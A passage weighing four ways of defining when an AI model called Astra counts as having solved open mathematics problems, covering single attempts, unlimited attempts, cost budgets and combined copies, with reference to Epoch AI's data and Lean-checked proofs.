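The single-attempt wording would leave out problems 548 and 571, which Astra solved in one of three attempts. Lean can check the proofs, so a mathematician who wanted either result would run the model again. The wording fairly describes what to expect from one request, but it is a poor guide to which problems will stay unsolved.

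Allowing any number of attempts counts those two problems as solved but ignores how much it cost to solve them. A later model that solved the same five problems on its first attempt, for $50 each, would get the same verdict as Astra did after more than $220,000 of attempts. The date of the crossing would also depend on how much the tester spent, so a tester with more money could have announced it earlier with the same weights.

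The wording with a budget would exclude any result that exceeded its limits, such as the disproof of problem 1 that cost $1,384, or whatever a company might find by spending $100,000 on a single problem. It is also the only one of the four that Epoch AI's data cannot settle. Astra clearly meets the terms on problems 74 and 126, but the published table doesn't give the cost of failed attempts at the other three. The extra attempts also had varying budgets and agent programs. To settle it, a tester would have to run the whole set again under the stated limits.

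Counting the work of all copies would include Epoch AI's five solutions and the proofs that OpenAI released in October. It would not show how many copies or how much money those proofs took, or whether any publicly available model could repeat them. The count would also depend on what people happened to try. If OpenAI and Epoch AI had spent their compute on something else that autumn, the threshold would not have been crossed, even though the models would have been just as good at mathematics.
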